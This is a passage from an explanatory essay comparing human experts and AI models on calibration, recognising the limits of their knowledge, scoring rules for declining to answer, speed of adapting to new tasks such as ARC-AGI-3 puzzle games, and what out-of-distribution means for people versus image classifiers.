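The groups were small, but bad luck can't explain the whole gap. If each Candidate Master had a 59% chance of finding the win, all 11 would miss it only about once in 18,000 tries. The case is weaker for the International Masters, where a result at least as poor as theirs would happen about 4% of the time. The 12 experts correctly predicted that stronger players would do better, but they misjudged how well each group would do.

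These experts had already seen the answer when they predicted other people's results. A solution often looks obvious once someone has pointed it out, so their predictions might have been lower if they had first tried the problem themselves. But they were judging players of about their own strength. Their average rating was 2231, between the averages of the Candidate Masters and the Masters in the experiment, and only 2 of the 22 players in those two groups found the win. The predictions are good evidence that strong players underestimate how easily a familiar solution can mislead people like themselves.

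### Physicians on easy and hard cases

A 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, described in CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, tested physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. The researchers gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. They presented each case in stages, starting with the patient's history, then the physical examination, then the test results. After each stage, the physicians listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

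The physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If we read the ratings as percentages, they were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones.

The second figure probably exaggerates how badly physicians judge themselves in practice, because the researchers chose the harder cases for their difficulty. Suppose a doctor reports 64% confidence in cases that feel similar, and is right in 64% of them. An experimenter who picks only from the 36% the doctor gets wrong will make this perfectly calibrated doctor look very overconfident. Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since the physicians were overconfident on the easier cases too.

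More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. CRICO reports that the physicians generally did not seek more tests or consultations for the difficult cases. They did ask for more reference materials when a case was harder, which suggests that they sensed some of the difficulty even though their confidence ratings barely reflected it. Looking up a disease gives a physician a chance to correct a mistaken diagnosis, regardless of how confident they said they were.

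### Whether expertise improves self-knowledge

Meyer's team tested only physicians, so they couldn't compare how well experts and nonexperts judge their own accuracy. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, made this comparison in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident than nonexperts overall, and more confident when right. But they were at least as confident as nonexperts when wrong, and their resolution (how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones) was about as low.

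These findings are consistent with each other if experts are sure of most of their answers and most of those answers are right. Their average confidence will then be close to their average accuracy, even if they can't tell which answers are wrong. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an expert, because experts are at least as confident in their wrong answers as laypeople are in theirs, and they have better credentials.

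Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask people about things that don't exist, as Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning did in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, they asked 100 people to rate their knowledge of personal finance in general and of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms. The same pattern appeared in biology, literature, philosophy and geography.

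When the researchers warned 49 people that some of the terms would be fictitious, those who considered themselves experts were still more likely to claim familiarity with fictitious ones such as "meta-toxins".

Feeling like an expert seems to be one reason people claim knowledge they don't have. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to take an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography than the others did, and were more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Because the assignment was random, the quiz must have caused the difference.

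Some people who reported slight familiarity may have been remembering something real. "Fixed-rate deduction" resembles "fixed-rate mortgage" and "standard deduction", and there is a real Cashmere in the neighbouring state of Washington. But such memories can't explain why an easy quiz increased the number of claims, since the quiz did not teach anyone about Cashmere.

These people were experts only in their own opinion. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* reports that self-rated financial knowledge predicted claims of false knowledge independently of actual knowledge. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) separated real from self-perceived expertise and found that real experts claimed less false knowledge. This protection was modest across 17 studies, according to the journal's newsletter (OBHDP, 2024). It was stronger among people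 who also thought of themselves as experts.

People can also misjudge how well they could explain something. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil asked people to rate their ability to explain various topics and then had them write full explanations. Many were surprised by how little they could explain. People with more education rated themselves accurately on generally familiar topics but overrated themselves on topics related to what they had studied at college.

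Fisher and Keil attribute this result to people not realising how much detail they have forgotten. A biology graduate remembers having understood how a cell divides and mistakes that memory for current understanding. A degree from years ago does not make someone an expert in the sense used here, so the result may not apply to a biologist who still works on cells. But it may apply very well to a specialist asked about a part of medicine they last studied at medical school.

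### Experts who judge other fields

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) describes experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. His main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the treatments and found that they did not work, Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and careless science.

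In Ballantyne's account, an expert needs enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers lack one or both in the field they have entered. He objects to their holding confident opinions about the answers to its questions, but not to their investigating them.

Ballantyne thinks experts often trespass on other fields because many questions belong to several fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in one of these can easily answer the whole question without noticing that part of it falls outside their field. This is plausible, but Ballantyne supports it with examples rather than a count of how often experts do it.

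His argument starts from a person who has realised that a question requires another field's evidence or skills. That person now has a reason to be less confident, unless they can give a good defence. Ballantyne considers three possible defences and thinks that experts can rarely use them:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is a good reason to ignore astrologers, but outsiders are poor judges of whether a field is worthless.
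- The expert's own evidence settles the question. If so, the expert needs to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.
- The expert's skills carry over. Even if they do, the expert still lacks the other field's evidence.

Skills do sometimes carry over. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which Cincinnati schoolboys fired air guns at an underwater target. Water bends light, so the target was not where it seemed to be. When the experimenters changed the depth of the water, boys who had learned about this effect needed fewer shots to hit the target than boys who had not. But they were still shooting at the same kind of target and could see when they missed. A chemist who gives his opinion on cancer treatment has moved much further from his field and may wait years to find out that he was wrong.

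Other philosophers think crossing into another field is justified more often. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a trespasser needs to know whose opinions to take seriously and when to be cautious about disagreeing. This knowledge is mostly practical and comes from long experience in a field, so an outsider almost always lacks it.

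Ordinary hospital work also suggests that a strict rule would go too far. When a surgeon recommends an operation, a heart specialist might object that the patient's heart would not survive it. The specialist is not a surgeon, but the objection falls within their own field, and nobody would want them to keep quiet. They would be overstepping if they told the surgeon where to cut.

Ballantyne's advice can help only experts who have noticed that they are trespassing. The heart specialist who mistakes shingles for heart disease has no reason to become more modest, because the case seems to be in their field. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, wants an account that also covers people who don't acknowledge that they are trespassing. He argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority over people who can't check the claims for themselves. This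 explains why Pauling's claims did more harm than a stranger's would have, but it doesn't help experts notice when they have left their field.

### Experts who decline to answer

Some professionals seem to recognize the limits of their expertise well. According to Kahneman and Klein, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. Forecasters know that someone in another town understands that town's weather better, and structural engineers know when to consult a chemical engineer or a structural engineer who works with different materials.

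Kahneman and Klein suggest that these professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Much the same conditions allow people to develop trustworthy intuition. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days can count how many were wet. A physician who rarely hears how patients fared can't check her judgments this way, so she can't learn whether she is right only half the time when she feels 70% sure.

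This evidence comes from what Klein had seen of such experts at work, not from an experiment that counted how often they declined. These professions also have named specialities, and the expert knows whom to call. Saying "ask a chemical engineer" is easier than recognising an unusual case that has no obvious specialist.

Referral can also work when experts are poor judges of their own limits. A hospital can require a second opinion on every scan of a certain kind, however sure the first radiologist feels. Airlines similarly require pilots to use checklists whether or not they feel they need them. If experts seem to know their limits better at work than in experiments, rules like these may be part of the reason.

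### Asking a language model how sure it is

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. If they have access to the model's internal numbers, they can also read the probability of each option. These measures may disagree. A model produces a stated percentage the same way it produces any other text, so it may write "90%" because people often write that, whether or not it is right nine times out of ten.

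Kim and colleagues also reported that the models they tested on the mARC questions were overconfident. GPT-4o's mistake about the patient without a brain fits this finding, since the right answer was in effect that one doesn't yet know enough.

Counting repeated answers fails to catch errors that are consistent. Claude was consistently wrong on five of the mARC questions that Shidara and colleagues singled out, and a hospital that trusted any answer the model kept repeating would have accepted all five wrong answers. The method would also miss the error of a physician whose firm but mistaken habit leads to the same wrong diagnosis every time.

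With small changes, most of the human experiments would work on models. A researcher could give specialists and models the same list of real and invented medical terms, with the same warning that some are fictitious, and ask how familiar each one is. The researcher should ask about familiarity rather than meaning because both a banker and a model can sensibly guess what "annualized credit" would mean if it existed, and such a guess is not a false claim to knowledge.

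The comparison would also need to test the three abilities separately. A model may correctly judge that it is weak at reading heart traces and still be sure of a wrong reading, as Kahneman was about the next officer candidate. MYCIN could flag a bacterium it had no entry for, but it could not detect that it had been given a bicycle instead of a patient.

### Making it worthwhile to decline

Whether a person or a model declines to answer depends partly on the scoring. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can then only help, so a sensible student never leaves a blank. Training a model with this kind of reward also encourages guessing, because a guess sometimes earns the reward and "I don't know" never does.

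A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose we want a model to answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). The expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so someone who is 75% sure expects 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for declining.

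The choice of penalty can reverse the order of two models. Take 100 questions and one model that answers everything, and another that declines when it is unsure:

| | Answers everything | Declines 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 57 |
| Wrong | 20 | 3 |
| Score with no penalty | 80 | 57 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 20 | 48 |

The cautious model is better for a clinic that can send the other 40 patients to a specialist. In a remote place with no specialist to take the cases it declines, the model that attempts every case might help more people. Physicians also have to choose between attempting a case and declining it. They learn to guess in exams that don't penalise guessing and to refer patients at work, so we would learn little from comparing exam scores about whether they or a model would hold back when it mattered.

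A model can become less overconfident just by becoming more accurate. If the older and newer models that led on mARC had both reported 90% confidence in every answer, the rise in the best score from 50% to 75% would have cut overconfidence from 40 points to 15, even though neither model's confidence would have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. To test whether newer models are better at recognizing their limits, researchers should compare the models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. Han and Dunning's experts would have looked much better on average overconfidence than on that comparison.

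## How quickly people and AI systems learn a new task

A test given right after a change measures how far someone's performance drops, but not how soon it recovers. Suppose two typists, Anna and Ben, each type 80 words a minute on an English keyboard and then switch to a French one. Anna drops to 40 words a minute but halves her remaining loss with every two hours of practice. Ben drops only to 60 but needs ten hours to halve his. Their speeds after t hours are:

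Anna: 80 − 40 × (1/2)^(t/2)

Ben: 80 − 20 × (1/2)^(t/10)

| Practice | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 |
| 2.5 hours | 63 | 63 |
| 10 hours | 79 | 70 |
| 20 hours | 80 | 75 |

In the first minute, Anna looks twice as brittle as Ben. But by the time both have fully recovered, the switch will have reduced her typing by about 6,900 words and his by about 17,300.

The initial drop in performance matters most in an emergency, since a pilot can't practise during an engine failure. The speed of recovery matters more for an accountant who will work under a new tax law for years. Most of the experiments described so far measured only the drop, so we don't know how long the bridge experts' extra loss under the new rules would have lasted.

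### Routine and adaptive experts

In *Two Courses of Expertise*, Hatano and Inagaki (1984) proposed that some experts would cope with change much better than others. Routine experts carry out a procedure quickly and accurately without understanding why it works. Adaptive experts understand why it works, so they can explain it, judge whether a variation would work, or modify it when conditions change.

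One example of a routine expert is an amateur gardener who keeps growing the same flowers in a greenhouse with automatic heat and humidity. A farmer who has dealt with odd weather and plant disease for years is more likely to be an adaptive expert. Both get good results in a normal year, so we couldn't tell them apart until something went wrong.

Hatano and Inagaki suggested three conditions that help people become adaptive experts. The material varies naturally, as crops and weather do, mistakes have minor consequences, so people feel free to experiment, and the people around them value understanding as well as speed. By this account, airline drills that always present an emergency in the same way would tend to produce routine experts.

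They called these suggestions speculation and said there was little evidence for them. The distinction can also become circular if we call experts adaptive only after seeing them adapt. A proper test would first measure how well experts understand their procedure, then change the task and compare how quickly they recover.

### Giving up a method that mostly works

People also have to abandon their old method, which is hard when it still gives mostly right answers. The fire commanders who made opposite predictions for a wildfire and an identical back burn were probably relying on such a method.

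In *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000) taught 60 students a version of this task. The students read the wind speed, the slope and the type of fire, then predicted whether the fire would spread uphill or downhill with the wind. The type of fire alone gave the right answer for 12 of the 16 practice fires, while wind and slope together gave it for all 16. One group started with a diagram of how wind and slope combine, another got it halfway through, and a third never saw it.

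The researchers then tested the students on new fires, including some that broke the simple rule:

| Group | Rule-breaking fires right, first half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram from the start | 45% | 38% |
| Diagram halfway through | 15% | 28% |
| No diagram | 18% | 28% |

Guessing would have scored 50%, so most students must have been following the simple rule. Students who were given the diagram halfway through did no better afterwards than those who never saw it. Lewandowsky and Kalish's team attribute this to blocking, in which a cue that already predicts the outcome keeps people from learning about other cues.

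The students may also have had little reason to change their approach. By the end, those who got the diagram halfway through were right on 80% of the rule-breaking fires they had practised on, probably because they had memorised them. The simple rule plus a few remembered exceptions worked well until new exceptions came up.

Some people switch to a new method quickly. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe a 1988 study in which one person practised mental multiplication for 500 sessions, then learned a more efficient method and became considerably faster almost at once. Unlike the students, who had to work out the new method from a diagram, this person was taught all of it.

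Switching approaches can also make performance worse for a while. Alan Lesgold and colleagues found that trainee radiologists became temporarily less accurate as they moved from recognising visual patterns to reasoning about which disease could explain them. Trainees tested during that period would have seemed to be losing skill, although they were learning a better approach.

### A video game without the usual cues

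People often learn new video games within minutes, which looks like strong evidence of flexibility. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much of this speed comes from what players already know. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and opens a door. They then disguised different parts of the game without changing its layout or shortest route.

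A different group of 120 online workers played each version. The researchers told them which keys to use but not what the goal was.

| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
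| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues disguised | 20 minutes | 40 |

With everything disguised, players took 11 times as long and died 12 times as often. The true difference is probably larger, because many people quit this version before finishing, even though Dubey and colleagues raised the pay to discourage it.

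Players recovered more slowly from some disguises than from others. When empty space looked like platforms and ladders, they struggled at first but sped up once they had learned which textures they could stand on or climb. When every platform also looked different, what players learned about one didn't help with the next, and they were still slow near the end.

The disguised games might simply have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a program that learned by trial and reward, starting with no knowledge of the world. It played a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. The program needed about 4 million actions whether or not the pictures were recognisable, while people needed about 3,000 with recognisable pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones.

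The program was less brittle than the people if brittleness is measured by the size of the drop. But it had no earlier knowledge to lose, and it still needed about 600 times as many actions as people playing the disguised game. The program needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its design made it tend to treat similar images alike.

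Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that reaching her was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden elsewhere.

### Unfamiliar games for people and AI

AI researchers now use a similar test, ARC-AGI-3, to compare people with language models. It is a set of 135 puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares, which the player changes by pressing a few keys or clicking on a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

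The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, but kept distinct objects, simple geometry and basic physics, including gravity. Players therefore lack the kind of cue that was also missing from the plain-block version of Dubey and colleagues' game. They can still look for objects, which helped the players in that study more than those cues did.

The score depends on how many actions an AI takes compared with people playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing the games, sets out the official formula for each level:

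level score = (median person's actions / AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the median person to finish a level scores 25% on it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that matched the median person on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%.

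Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason at any length between moves without losing points, so the score measures how much experience the model needs, not how much time or money.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans can solve 100% of the games. This figure describes the group rather than a typical person, because the foundation had about ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

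ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. They add up to 145 completed games in 342 first attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder, so the typical person probably finishes fewer of them.

The selection rule lets fairly hard games through. If each person has a 20% chance of finishing a game, there is about a 62% chance that at least two out of ten will finish it. The older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have the same gap between group and individual results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that panels of people solved all of those puzzles, while the average person scored 60%.

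People might have done better with more patience. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and only $5 for each game they finished, so they had little reason to stay with a hard one. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, though players could spend up to 30.

The median in the formula also leaves out everyone who failed the level, so an average person's score, with zeros for unfinished levels, would be well below 100%. *momom2's shortform*, an online critique, complains that the foundation defines human performance as 100% without reporting the average person's score, and calls the contrast with AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis to get a desired result. The complaint about the 100% is fair, but the gap at the time was real, because people finished many of the games and the best AI scored below 1%.

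### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The gap closed very quickly. These are the best official scores on the private games, using the revised scoring for the first one:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own context handling | 99.9% |

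The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. No higher official score seems to have appeared by early October.

Astra's two scores differ because of what the model could remember. In the standard setup, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write for itself. In the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning, and software condensed older material when the text became too long for the model to take into account at one time.

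Memory mattered more than long reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" when it could keep its earlier work, but 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard setup. OpenAI had already found something similar with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's higher score relied on software that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason to use standard scores when comparing models with each other, but the higher score may be fairer when comparing a model with people. A person remembers why they made their last move, while a model in the standard setup is more like someone with amnesia who has to rely on a notebook.

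With OpenAI's context handling and maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This suggests that AI does not always need far more experience than people to learn something new. The result applies only to games with fixed rules and a definite goal, a limit ARC Prize also stresses.

Astra may also have practised on similar games. The foundation warned in March that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games, and it suspects that something like this happened with its older puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning without being told it. If Astra had similar practice, its score would partly reflect the games' similarity to its training rather than an ability to learn unfamiliar games quickly.

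The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also claimed that AI reasoning is tied to what a model knows, while human reasoning is not "bound by domain knowledge". The disguised video games suggest that the claim about humans is too strong. Players didn't need to know that particular game, but they relied heavily on knowing what ladders, keys and objects usually do.

### How people and models correct wrong beliefs

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, then compared 144 successful attempts with written records from language models. Both the people and the models drew on familiar things. One person took an object for a teleporting pipe from the Mario games and dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model compared a game to peg solitaire.

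People corrected 11 of the 15 wrong beliefs they stated about the rules (73%), and models in successful runs corrected 451 of 593 (76%). These rates are close, but the human rate is based on very few beliefs. Both rates are probably higher than they would be for all players, because a player who never corrects an important mistake is likely to fail and be left out of the comparison.

### What remains after the game

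A model adapts during a game because the rules it has worked out are in its context and affect what it writes next. The internal numbers set in training don't change, so when the session ends, that learning is lost unless someone saves the model's notes and gives them to it again.

Developers can make learning last by retraining the model, which changes its internal numbers. This usually takes many examples, and training on one task can make a model worse at others. Some systems do a small amount of retraining on each problem as they solve it, a method called test-time training. In 2024, a system using this method scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of the first ARC-AGI test.

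| Learner | What changes | What remains a week later |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Memory | Usually a good part of the skill, with some details forgotten |
| A model learning in its context | The text it can draw on | Nothing, unless someone saves that text |
| A retrained model | Its internal numbers | The new skill, in every copy of the retrained model |

Fast recovery helps much less without lasting memory. If Anna practised on the French keyboard for two hours a day but forgot everything overnight, she would average about 51 words a minute every day. Ben, the slower learner, would average 61 on the first day and keep improving.

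A model may apply a new tax law correctly as soon as an accountant pastes the text into its context, but the accountant has to supply the text again in the next session. A human colleague may make more mistakes in the first week but doesn't need to be given the law again each day.

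## What is out-of-distribution for a person?

AI researchers have a precise definition of out-of-distribution, but it is hard to apply to people. For example, the French keyboard was new to Anna and Ben, but they knew every letter on it. Whether it was outside their experience depends on whether we go by where the keys are or what they do.

### The definition for machines

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. It learns from pairs, each with an input x, such as a photograph, and the right answer y, such as "dog". If P(x, y) is the probability of coming across a given pair, a test is out-of-distribution when these probabilities differ from those in training:

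P(x, y) in training ≠ P(x, y) in the test

The probability of a pair is the product of two others:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often an input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer for that input. Either can change without the other. Blurring a photograph of a dog changes the input, but the right answer is still "dog". A new tax law leaves an accountant's receipts the same but changes which ones are deductible.

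Someone who has truly learned a rule needs no new information when only the inputs change, because the rule still gives the right answers. If the rule itself changes, they need to be told the new one or get feedback. Otherwise the task may not be solvable, and failing it would not be brittleness.

The rule can also change while the individual cases stay the same. For instance, the same test result pointed to heart disease in the heart specialist's clinic but to lung disease on the general ward, where heart disease was less common.

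The formula compares whole distributions, so we can't use it to decide whether a single case is out-of-distribution. Almost every photograph is new if we compare it pixel by pixel with earlier ones, so researchers have to decide which differences matter. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with an older test that used blurred and noisy pictures. They easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, so blur was no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on such collections.

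The new test uses six stranger distortions. The older test scored about 40 for distance from the web images and the new one about 70, as measured with another neural network on a scale where identical collections score 0. This is reasonable evidence that the new pictures are more unusual, but a network's measure of similarity may not match a person's.

### Why people have no training set

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that people do not have a finite, controlled training distribution. We can't even count what a person has seen without arbitrary choices. A five-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has had about 79 million waking seconds. Counting one new image a minute gives 1.3 million images, about as many as in ImageNet, a standard set of training photographs. Counting one each time the eyes settle on a new spot gives about 200 million.

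Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, count the images a person sees in two ways. Their minimum is one image per minute and their maximum is one per eye movement, which is more than a hundred times as many. The variety of images matters as well as the number. Recordings from head-mounted cameras show that toddlers see only a few objects of each kind, but see those few very often.

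People also keep learning during the test. Someone who plays 20 games from shuffled starting positions is more used to them by the last game. A researcher can freeze a model's weights during a test, but Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) note in *Direct-fit to nature* that the brain has no strict division between training and testing.

Hasson and colleagues describe evolution as a kind of training that sets up circuits, such as those in the retina, before a child sees anything. Other people then pass on what earlier generations learned, for example by naming objects and teaching the child to read. If we count all this as part of a person's training, that training covers far more than one lifetime.

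People also choose much of their experience. A driver who is afraid of ice stays at home when it freezes, and a chess player who does badly in an opening may stop playing it. Because their weaknesses affect what they practise, even a complete record of their experience would not be a random sample of the cases they could have met.

The developers of most large commercial models do not disclose their training data in full, so an outsider who says that a problem is new to GPT-5 is often guessing, much as they would be with a person. It is safer to test with problems written after the model's release or pictures too artificial to be common anywhere.

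### Three places to draw the line

Without a record of a person's past experience, we can still ask whether they have met similar cases before, whether the rules of the task have changed, and how far they have to extrapolate from what they know.

The computer scientist François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, distinguished three degrees of generalisation in 2019. Local generalisation is handling new examples of a known task that are similar to the training examples. Broad generalisation is handling a wide range of related tasks and situations nobody prepared for. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

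| | Has the person met similar cases? | Does the old rule still apply? | Size of the leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a move on a random chessboard | Almost never | Yes | Broad |
| Playing a bridge hand when the lowest card wins | Yes, but not under this rule | No | Broad |
| Recognising an upside-down face | Rarely | Yes | Local or broad |

A chess player facing a random board has left the training distribution if we judge by exposure, because the position is unfamiliar, but not if we judge by the rules, which still determine the best move. The reverse is true of a bridge player after a rule change, because the hand is ordinary but the best card to play is different. This is one reason people disagree about whether bridge with changed rules is a new game.

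Both cases require broad generalisation, so the amount of generalisation doesn't distinguish them. It is more useful for distinguishing both from extreme cases, such as a puzzle game whose rules and goal are unknown.

The rarity of an input doesn't reliably predict how much a person's performance will drop. Turning a picture upside down makes faces much harder to recognise, and it affects faces more than most other objects, such as houses, even though people rarely see those upside down either. One explanation is that people have far more practice at telling faces apart than houses, so they have more specialised skill to lose. If so, an upside-down face affects most people as a random board affects a chess master, though on a smaller scale.

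For testing whether experts are brittle, an unfamiliar case under unchanged rules is the cleanest choice, because the expert needs no new information.

### Measuring unfamiliarity by difficulty

Xu and colleagues propose to avoid the missing record altogether. They measure how far an image is from normal by how much worse people do on it:

score = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on clear images) / standard deviation of the logits on clear images

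The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. If people get 95% of clear images right, their odds are 19 to 1 and the logit is 2.94. If blurring reduces this to 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on clear images, the score would be −3.1.

This puts very different distortions on one scale and identifies images that are useless for comparing people with machines. The distortions fell into four groups, and people did no better than guessing in the most severe group.

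However, the score measures difficulty, not unfamiliarity. Most people have seen thick fog many times and still can't recognise much in it, so fog would count as far out of distribution. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) gives the opposite example of a person at a carnival who has never seen a shower of confetti but easily recognises objects through it. Confetti would count as in distribution even though it is new to that person.

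The score also can't be used to test whether people are brittle, because if only images that people fail on count as out-of-distribution, people will fail on out-of-distribution images by definition.

### The argument that people mostly interpolate

Hasson and colleagues think people look flexible because they have learned from such a wide range of cases. In their view, the brain, like artificial networks, mostly interpolates (judges a new case from known cases on all sides of it) rather than extrapolates (goes beyond the known cases).

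They illustrate this with a small network that learned to predict points on a wave. They trained it on 10,000 points with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in this range as well as the correct formula did, but failed when x was further from zero. They then replaced the wave outside this range with an irregular line that followed no simple formula, and trained the network on points from −15 to 15. Now it did well across the whole range without having discovered a general rule, because its training data covered that range.

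People know roughly 5,000 faces, while one commercial network learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people and could recognise new people very accurately. Hasson and colleagues predict that the network would perform more like a person if it learned from only 5,000 people. They also argue that a network trained only on Western faces would do worse on East Asian ones, as do many people who grew up seeing few East Asian faces.

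If that view is right, experts should do well where they have a lot of experience and badly where they have little or none. Chess masters' poorer memory for random boards fits this prediction, as does people's trouble with the disguised video game.

The claim that people only interpolate is hard to test. Nobody knows everything a person has seen, so we can attribute almost any success to some similar experience. For example, someone who recognises a friend through confetti has probably seen falling snow. If we can always widen the range of relevant experience afterwards, the claim rules out very little.

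It is also unclear what being inside the range means when cases have many features. Suppose someone has seen 1,000 faces, each with 1,000 features that vary independently. The chance that a new face lies between the lowest and highest values seen so far on every feature is

(999 / 1001)^1000 ≈ 0.14

So 86% of new faces would fall outside the range on at least one feature. With only 100 independent features, the figure would be 18%. Real features are related. A wide face tends to have widely spaced eyes, for example, so Hasson and colleagues can reply that faces vary in far fewer ways than a list of measurements suggests. But then whether a person is interpolating depends on how we describe the faces.

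A more serious objection is that people can follow a rule they have just heard. An adult who understands carrying can add in base 9 after a short explanation, without first seeing thousands of sums. Hasson and colleagues partly accept this, writing that people at their best look for global rules and can extrapolate to new situations. They leave open how this ability grows out of interpolation.

The argument is therefore more convincing for quick recognition, as in the chess recall experiments, than for deliberate reasoning.

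### People and classifiers under the same distortions

Vision researchers can compare people and machines more directly by showing both the same distorted pictures. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. The researchers collected 82,880 answers and compared them with those of three well-known neural networks.

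People and networks did about equally well when the pictures only lost or changed their colours. People were more robust to all the other distortions, slightly for some, such as low contrast, and by a larger margin for others, such as blur and noise. Under strong noise, one network labelled almost every picture "bottle".

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on the distortions. These networks beat people on the exact distortion they had learned but did very badly on others. One network learned to recognise objects through salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It then scored no better than guessing on another kind of noise that looks much the same to people but changes every pixel by a random amount.

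This is one of the clearest examples of machine brittleness. Geirhos and colleagues note that people had never seen many of these exact distortions either. But people had spent their lives looking at things through rain, dirty windows and bad light.

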